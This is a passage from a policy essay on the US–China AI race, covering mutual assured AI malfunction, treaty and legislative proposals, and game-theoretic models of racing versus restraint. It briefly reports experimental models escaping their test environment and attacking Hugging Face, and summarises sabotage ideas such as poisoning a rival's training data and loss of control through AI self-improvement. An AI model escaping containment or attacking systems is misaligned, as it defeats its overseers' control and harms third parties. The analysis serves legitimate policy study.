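If Chinese leaders did adopt the American argument, it would be self-defeating, since two countries cannot both be safely ahead. This would create a security dilemma, and some steps that preserve the American lead would make it worse. For example, the chip restrictions of November 2026 aim to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard. The restrictions may well slow China down, but they also give Chen's ministry another reason to call AI a battleground.

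So leadership is the safest course only if the lead is large enough to let the government delay development for safety work, and the government is willing to do so. Researchers would also have to be able to use the extra months to make systems more reliable. And the rival would have to accept being behind, without stealing the leader's models or attacking the data centres that run them. The strategists who favour deterrence think a rival would not accept this.

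### How deterrence by sabotage is supposed to work

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want abilities that a pause would forbid, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a US congressional commission had recommended. They argue that satellites would spot the site, that many of the best researchers on it would have to be Chinese nationals, and that China would act before the project succeeded.

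Their alternative starts from what China would do instead. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state whether the rival kept control of it or not. The state will therefore try to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of ways to do so:

1. Spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secret sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the model so that it turns out badly.
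3. Open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

The state building the system can do little about this. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Putting them underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees. A government that understands this will expect its project to fail and won't start it, and its rivals will reason the same way.

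Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers and needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation.

Under MAIM, a state holds back because it expects an attack, not because it thinks superintelligence is a bad idea, so it has good reason to start again if it finds a way to protect or hide its data centres. But MAIM doesn't require rivals to trust each other, and it leaves most AI development unrestricted. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make its own chips and drones and to compete hard, as long as it stops short of a strategic monopoly.

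### What MAIM requires

States have to be able to see each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy for now, since one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the office messaging program Slack would let a state spy on most AI companies. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a data centre was building a forbidden model.

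States also need to know what will provoke an attack, or they might sabotage a data centre that only runs a chatbot. The clearest candidate for a red line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think a recursion at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control, even with the best existing safeguards. This is no longer a remote worry, since the prospect of AI improving itself was among the reasons that American AI leaders gave for a slowdown in September 2026, according to Xinhua.

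States also have to control escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They recommend developing better cyberweapons to make missile strikes unnecessary, and building data centres far from cities in case missiles are used anyway. They would also have states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 so that both would stay vulnerable. This seems inconsistent with their claim that MAIM needs no treaty. Inspections and limits on fortification are the kind of arms control they think rivals will cheat on, although here states could use the threat of sabotage to enforce them.

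### Could the threats start a war?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues don't find the threat believable, because each country has hundreds of AI-related targets and neither could hit all those in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because hackers can sabotage a project instead. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. But Iran repaired the damage and went on enriching uranium, so Stuxnet is better evidence that sabotage can delay a project than that it can stop one.

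Choosing when to attack is even harder. Mazarr sees no obvious point at which a state should do so, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps. A state that attacks early will be acting on weak evidence, but one that waits for certainty may wait too long, since a rival that reached superintelligence first could use it to block the attack. Mazarr and his colleagues warn that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

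Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets Cold War deterrence backwards. Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatened to strike only if the other did, whereas under MAIM each side threatens to strike first, in response to research. This seems to me the most serious problem with the idea. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but from outside, a bid for world domination might look much like the training of a better coding assistant.

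The disagreement extends to what governments should build. Mazarr wants data centres dispersed and hardened to remove the temptation to attack them, while Hendrycks and colleagues want them kept vulnerable so that nobody is tempted to race. A believer in MAIM could easily conclude that a country following Mazarr's advice was preparing to race ahead.

Leaders might also attack because they are wrong about what AI can do. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that their decisions depend on what they believe. Even if Fearon is right that AI cannot disarm a nuclear power, a government may strike if it thinks its rival is about to use AI to do so. Mueller adds that a government may not know who carried out a cyberattack or sabotage, which makes it hard to deter such attacks by threatening to retaliate. AI systems can also attack without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI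 reported in the summer of 2026 that experimental models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that stores code. If something similar happened to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might suspect that an American had ordered it.

History gives some reason to doubt that states will be so quick to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government that let a hostile power get nuclear weapons might also let one get a very good AI system, especially if it wasn't sure what the system could do. That would make war less likely than Mazarr fears, but MAIM wouldn't deter anyone.

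For MAIM to work, governments would need to spot a dangerous project early and roughly agree on what counts as one. Sabotage would have to stop the project, or delay it long enough to matter, without the victim treating it as an act of war. Leaders would also have to believe that superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth attacking over, and expect their rivals to believe it too. Mazarr sees little sign of this so far in either Washington or Beijing. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, which suggests they don't expect their data centres to be sabotaged.

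If MAIM worked, it might delay superintelligence and give researchers more time to learn how to control it. But some of its methods could make existing AI worse. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest poisoning a rival's training data and corrupting its models, and they note that training is unpredictable enough to hide the damage. A developer that didn't notice could sell the damaged model to hospitals, banks and armies.

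## The case for binding rules instead of promises

Many people who distrust promises of self-restraint want governments to limit AI by law, apply the limits to everyone and punish whoever breaks them. These people do not want to win an AI race or sabotage one.

### Why voluntary limits favour those who ignore them

In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to what their systems can do, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026), Philippe Fauchet, an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, welcomed the limits but doubted that companies would keep them by choice. He argued that a company with a stricter standard than its rivals "simply falls behind them", so voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them".

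Suppose five equally skilled companies build frontier AI. Four of them promise to test each new model for six months before releasing it, while the fifth tests for one month. The fifth company's models will always be five months newer than the others', so customers and investors will move to that company, and it will soon be able to afford the largest models. The most capable AI will then come from the company that tests least, even though the other four kept their promise.

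The selection argument holds even if only one company is careless, because careful companies lose influence over the technology by being careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, everyone is tempted to defect.

Some people in the industry seem to agree. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. They would have had less reason to ask if one company could slow down alone without falling behind its competitors.

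Fauchet thinks the same is true of countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It also estimates that if both countries paused but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

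But the argument is weaker for countries than for companies. A company that falls behind may lose its investors and close, whereas the United States or China would still exist if it fell behind. With only two leaders, each can also make its restraint depend on the other's. And the argument only works when a limit makes a state give up a significant advantage. A state that keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons probably gives up very little, so a rival that ignored the same limit would not gain much.

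### What campaigners asked for

At the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Replying for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls but said the situation "requires practical solutions". He said AI companies had shown almost daily that "they cannot be trusted to self-regulate".

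Aguirre wanted every country to require companies to get a licence before developing a system and again before releasing it. Companies would be liable for the harm their systems cause, and executives could face criminal charges. Governments would halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They would also bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets.

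The most direct answer to the selection argument is to deny market access to companies that ignore the limits, so that they lose customers instead of gaining them. A single jurisdiction with a large market could do this without waiting for a treaty. It wouldn't work on military laboratories, because they have no customers.

A week earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had sent the leaders of the US Senate a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups conceded that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency, but said that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to write the safety standards and independent auditors to check that companies met them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) likewise argued that only legislation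 could require safeguards at all companies, and cited social media as an example of what happens when technology companies regulate themselves.

### What a treaty on superintelligence would contain

Drafts of an AI treaty go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wrote a much longer one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. The treaty would begin with the United States and China, and other countries would join later.

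The treaty would mainly limit the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Anyone could train freely below 10²² calculations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. By 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the first of them GPT-4. The treaty would therefore forbid training a new model with even a tenth of the calculations used for GPT-4, although people could keep using existing models.

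A fixed ceiling would not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The treaty would therefore also ban some research into better algorithms and chips. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress.

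They also wanted the halt to come before AI could do most AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be far more intrusive. That point looks much closer in December 2026 than it did when they wrote.

The monitor would be a new international body whose American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above the lower threshold. It could pause a run it considered alarming. A council above it, at first made up of only the United States and China, would decide everything unanimously.

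A country accused of cheating would have five days to answer. If the council confirmed a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility developing superintelligence, and would have to explain publicly why.

These penalties would be easiest to use against small countries. The council's two members, the United States and China, must agree unanimously, so it could hardly confirm a violation that one of them denied. The other would then have to act alone, much as under Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence by sabotage. But a ban on training above a stated limit would give it the clear trigger that Mazarr found missing, which is a better basis for acting than a guess about a rival's intentions.

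A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. During that year, the other members could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate. This would close an obvious loophole if the departing country obeyed, but a government that left to build superintelligence would have every reason to keep its chips.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and give up some benefits of better AI. They also say the political will for it does not exist. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, acknowledges that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

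MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once, so its suggested path begins with voluntary promises. Washington and Beijing would first promise jointly not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials, notify each other of major training runs and make further voluntary commitments before negotiating binding limits.

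### How the United States could bind itself

A state can also limit itself through its own laws. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed four major bills to do this for frontier AI, but none is law. American companies do face some binding rules, because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

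*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act requires the least of companies, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. But an earlier text, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), shows how a law can define a vague worry precisely. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would help cause certain kinds of incidents, such as the release of a biological weapon, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

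Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that the Trump administration already has a similar process in practice, so the bill would mainly turn a policy that a president can drop into a law that only Congress can repeal.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, in effect letting it ban fully automated research. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said the aim was to ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of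 Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright. Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve their companies. The bill would commit the United States to seeking agreements against superintelligence abroad. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto the bill.

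That bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already do. Anyone can tell whether a developer has crossed MIRI's threshold, but it measures the size of a training run rather than the danger of the resulting system.

The SAFE AI Act would bind American companies much more tightly than the American government. It would allow officials to limit the growth of AI but not require them to, and an administration that wanted to race probably wouldn't do so. The Sanders bill would give China more assurance, because the ban would be in the law itself. But from China's perspective, any of these laws would still be unilateral restraint, and the selection argument would apply to the United States as a whole.

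### Can law bind a great power?

No court can force a great power to keep a treaty. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its authority, and the United States and China can each veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to enforce a judgment. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. States can also sign a treaty and cheat in secret. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and kept a large biological weapons programme.

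Treaties are also slow. The US Senate has to approve them by a two-thirds majority, a step the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons never had to go through. Ordinary laws can be slow too. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, whereas a White House task force gave developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

Countries sometimes hold back without a binding rule. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which Fauchet gives as proof that global agreements can work, but the countries that have these weapons have never signed a treaty forbidding their use. Fear of retaliation explains much of their restraint, and a sense that using the bomb would be monstrous may explain some of the rest.

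The best reply is that law can be useful without a world court. A treaty binds companies through national laws, and national courts can fine a company, close it or imprison its executives. If every American company has to test for six months, the careful ones no longer lose customers to an American rival that tests for only one month. The selection argument is therefore a strong reason for domestic law, though a weaker one for treaties.

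Some laws can also outlast the government that made them. American presidents have left arms control treaties without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but a president can't repeal a statute unless both houses vote for it. If the United States joined an AI treaty and also wrote its limits into domestic law, a later president who left the treaty would still have to enforce the limits at home.

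This protection would be weaker in China, where courts answer to the Communist Party. A Chinese law could stop a company from training a forbidden model, but a judge could hardly stop the party's leaders from ordering one. Domestic law would therefore give American negotiators less assurance about China than it would give Chinese negotiators about the United States.

A written definition of a breach would help both countries equally. The Shenzhen agreement does not publicly define human involvement in military decisions. If an officer approved a hundred targets in an hour because a computer recommended them, each government could say the agreement had been kept.

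## Whether racing serves a great power's own interest

Several economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of when restraint leaves a country better off than racing. In most of the models, the answer depends on how much the winner gains, how much speed helps, how much danger speed adds and how bad a disaster would be.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states are developing the same powerful AI system, and each must proceed either carefully or quickly. The numbers below are only illustrative.

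- The winner gains 100 if there is no disaster. The loser gains nothing.
- A careful winner causes a disaster 5 percent of the time, and a fast winner 30 percent of the time.
- A disaster destroys the prize and costs both states *D*.
- If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A fast state beats a careful one 80 percent of the time.

If both go carefully, each has a 47.5 percent chance of winning safely (half of 95 percent), and there is a 5 percent chance of disaster. Each can therefore expect 47.5 − 0.05*D*. The other results follow in the same way:

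| A state's choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47.5 − 0.05*D* | 19 − 0.25*D* |
| Fast | 56 − 0.25*D* | 35 − 0.3*D* |

Against a careful rival, going fast adds 8.5 to the expected prize and 20 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so it is worth it only if *D* is below 42.5. Against a fast rival, going fast adds 16 to the expected prize and only 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so it is worth it only if *D* is below 320.

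When *D* is below 42.5, speed is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *D* is 20, for example, both states race and expect 29 each, although each would expect 46.5 if both were careful. Between 42.5 and 320, each state prefers to match the other, as in a stag hunt. Above 320, care is better even if the rival races.

Within the middle range, how sure a state must be that its rival will be careful varies widely with *D*. If *D* is 50, the state should be careful only if it is at least 90 percent sure. If *D* is 200, it needs to be only 16 percent sure.

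The upper threshold is so high because a state facing a fast rival lowers the chance of disaster only from 30 to 25 percent by being careful. If fast states always beat careful ones, caution would not lower the chance at all, and a state facing a fast rival would do better to race, however terrible the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a catastrophe everyone shares cancels out when competitors compare racing with waiting, so even an enormous one may not deter them.

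In this example, the loser only misses out on the prize. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the loser would consider losing much worse. If a safe loss also subtracted 100 from the loser's payoff, the two thresholds would rise from 42.5 to 185 and from 320 to 740.

### When a pause pays

The closest published model to this example comes from RAND. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) a benefit *A* and the other country a smaller benefit *B*. If either country speeds up, both pay a cost *c*. A country that goes at the normal pace while its rival speeds up wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

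(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by speeding up alone. If being first is worth 100 more than being second, and a slower country wins 20 percent of the time, then racing is the better choice until the shared cost reaches 30. Above 30, each country would rather match the other. In this model, a country should never hold back alone, because it bears the full cost as soon as its rival speeds up.

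Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one develops AGI. Cooperation is easier if AGI probably won't arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. So when being first is worth a lot, restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, when it matters most.

Roussel and colleagues add a leader and a laggard. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. In their model, a state should join a rival's pause if

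*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^−*B*)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

*C* is how bad losing control is, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. *W* is how much worse losing safely is than winning safely, *q* is the state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85. *B* is how much racing improves the odds of winning, and it shrinks as states become less certain what it takes to build superintelligence.

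If two equal states are racing, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about whether speed will win, each state should match the other's pause once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. It should pause alone only if the harm is about 8.9 times that value. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state has less reason to take risks for speed when it is less sure that speed will win.

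A laggard has a larger *q*, so it needs a stronger reason to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. With little uncertainty, the leader would pause alone once the harm from losing control reached 1.35 times the value of a safe win, but the laggard wouldn't join until the harm reached about 3.6 times that value. Between those thresholds, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. This supports the American worry that China would exploit a pause, but it also means that a leader that is far enough ahead might want to pause anyway.

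In the model, a state that "pauses" is developing AI extremely carefully and can still win, so the word is slightly misleading. A state that stopped altogether would give up more.

Other recent work reaches different conclusions partly because it makes different assumptions about what states have to fear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that states care more about relative capability than about absolute safety, which produces a prisoner's dilemma in which they cut safety to a minimum. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could make cooperation possible. Katzke and Futerman get their stag hunt by assuming that a race is very dangerous even for the winner. None of these models can show which assumptions are correct.

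### Enmity, rivals and information

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams, each with a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

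A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With no enmity, teams don't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. How safe the winner is depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*).
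- If each team knows only its own skill, *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*.

Safety can't go above 1 in any of these cases. When *μ* is 2, so that the most skilled team possible has twice as much to gain from its skill as from dropping every precaution, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

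| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Enmity makes winning more important, and extra rivals usually make it harder to win safely. Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities also raises the danger. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it, and a team that knows a strong rival is close behind will take risks to stay ahead, even if it is very skilled itself.

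But the teams in the model choose only once and can't wait for better safety methods. At the highest enmity, they also consider human extinction no worse than a rival's success. Few leaders would say they believe that, so the larger numbers in the table are probably too high for a race that could kill everyone.

The model also leaves out luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model of two states, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m* × lead)), where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant and *m* is how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 2, and a 73 percent chance if *m* is 10.

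More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety makes a bigger difference to who wins. In the main example, letting both states know each other's capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6, and more dangerous when *m* is above that. A state that learns it is far behind can decide to give up, but two close rivals can learn that a little recklessness would decide the race.

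Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the United States built most of the 1,000-plus missiles it had by 1965 after learning it was ahead, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. In the space race, by contrast, information increased competition. Sputnik, the first satellite, showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up.

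It is hard to know how decisive AI is. If developers can reliably get better models from larger training runs, a small lead may matter a great deal, and a country that learned its rival was only weeks behind might cut its testing short.

### Races in which states can wait

A state can change its speed over time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn more about a risky technology. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker but safer version, or wait.

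When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard waits. The race is dangerous when the laggard is very averse to losing and close enough to win by taking large risks. Stafford and colleagues find that such a race can become safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete without taking as much risk. Armstrong and colleagues seem to disagree, since they find close races the most dangerous, but the teams in their model can't wait and learn.

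This result is a problem for anyone who wants to keep China slightly behind. Scher and colleagues estimated a six-month gap, which makes China look more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may work better than simply helping laggards. In their model, more enmity never makes the race safer.

They also find that safety research can make disaster more likely. In the two-state example, if *D* is 400, both states go carefully and the chance of disaster is 5 percent. If researchers then cut the risk of going fast from 30 to 10 percent, speed becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states race, and the chance of disaster doubles to 10 percent. Further progress would reduce the danger, since both states are already racing and can't respond by speeding up.

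Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about safety research. They model two companies, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. AI poses no danger while it stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster could happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

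A company's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrink at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's improves. Whether the companies race depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make an endless race exactly as bad as it really is:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they race.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, they might both race or might both keep pace with safety research.
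- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace can last, but a race in which both always go at top speed can't.

With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up, raising *g* to 0.8, they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a smaller danger would be enough to make restraint worthwhile. This is because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that keep pace with faster safety research give up less progress. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research instead makes a reckless choice less dangerous, and real research could have both effects.

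In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's choice also depends on how far AI is already ahead of safety research. If the gap is large, the leader keeps racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and existing systems would stay dangerous in the meantime. A government that believes AI is far ahead of what is safe may therefore see less point in slowing down than one that believes it is only slightly ahead.

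The two powers' companies cooperate by each threatening to race if the other does. The threat works less well if companies can hide their newest models, because a cheater can build up a lead before anyone notices. In intermediate cases, restraint may survive only if cheating is detected quickly enough.

Information about rivals helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although it did harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't respond if one speeds up later, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn whether a rival has broken the arrangement and can punish it. Governments would probably want inspectors who could detect a sudden acceleration without revealing exactly who is ahead, but it may be difficult to detect an acceleration without also learning who is ahead.

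Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest a trade in which the leader shares some technical knowledge and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because both sides gain from keeping it. But when the benefit of being ahead is large, the deal works only for certain sizes of gap between the rivals.

### When promises need penalties

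*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can promise to be safe. A developer that ignores precautions works faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Over time, developers copy the most successful strategies.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, everyone benefits from the faster progress when the risk of disaster is below one third. When the risk is between one third and about 78 percent, everyone would be better off being safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Above that, developers choose safety out of self-interest.

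Penalties are therefore useful only in the middle range. But regulators may not know the risk in advance, and punishing all unsafe work would slow useful innovation when the risk is low. Han and colleagues suggest letting developers decide whether to sign a safety agreement and punishing only those who sign and then break it. Developers that refuse to sign face no penalty, but those willing to sign won't hold back when competing against them.

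The penalty needs to hurt the cheater much more than the punisher. If slowing a cheater down slows the punisher down just as much, some developers will sign the agreement and break it. An outside institution can also impose the penalty, with similar results.

This is a good argument for backing promises with penalties, but it fits companies better than great powers. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, as a faulty product might, whereas an escaped superintelligence would hurt everyone. One great power also can't easily slow another down. The United States already withholds advanced chips from China, so it has less to threaten with if China breaks an agreement.

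### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as one player. But even if a government decides to be careful, several companies in the country may still race, and their choices may look more like the second row of Armstrong and colleagues' table than the first. Roussel and colleagues add that politicians compete in elections, which can make a short-term gain more attractive to them than the country's long-term interest.

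Leaks could make a race safer or more dangerous. In the two-state example, speed benefits a state only if it beats a careful rival more than 68 percent of the time, even if a disaster does it no harm beyond losing the prize. If spying kept the two countries so close that speed no longer won the race, neither would have a good reason to be reckless. But spies could also pass a dangerous system to a government that didn't know how to control it, and none of these models includes that possibility.

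The two-option models also exclude partial safety, such as continuing development with much stricter tests. Roussel and colleagues suspect this would be best only in very specific circumstances, but they haven't modelled it.

The most important omission may be disagreement about the danger. Abraham and colleagues, for example, assume that both countries judge the benefits and risks in the same way. In the two-state example, suppose one government thinks *D* is 400 and the other thinks it is 20. The first will be careful, the second will race, and the chance of disaster will be 25 percent. If the first government instead thinks *D* is 100, it would be careful if its rival were careful too. But once it realises that the other government thinks *D* is only 20, it will also race, and the chance of disaster will be 30 percent. A government therefore needs to know how great its rival thinks the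 danger is, as well as what its rival can build.

### Which beliefs favour restraint

Restraint is in a state's own interest, even if its rival races, when its leaders believe that a disaster would be several times as bad as winning would be good and that their own caution would noticeably reduce the risk. If they believe that a disaster would be less bad than that, but still bad enough to outweigh the gain from racing while the rival holds back, restraint is worthwhile only if they expect the rival to hold back too. Restraint is a sacrifice if they think that the danger is small, that speed nearly guarantees victory, or that losing to the rival would be almost as bad as a disaster.

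Extinction would be worse than losing almost any competition, but leaders who believe AI could cause it have reason to favour restraint only if they also believe that racing makes it much more likely. In the two-state example, if going fast raised the winner's chance of causing a disaster from 5 to only 6 percent, racing would always be the better choice unless the harm from the disaster was about 35 times the value of the prize. Two leaders who agree about how terrible a disaster would be could therefore still disagree about whether to race.

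## How voluntary restraint fared with earlier weapons and technologies

History is better evidence than mathematical models of what leaders do when restraint would mean giving something up, though models can show how leaders' beliefs lead to a race or a pause. Governments have stopped testing nuclear weapons, destroyed their biological weapons, withdrawn short-range nuclear weapons and promised not to blow up satellites. Biologists have also paused some of their own experiments. These cases differ in what each side gave up, how valuable it was, whether rivals followed, whether anyone could check compliance, and how the restraint ended.

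### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

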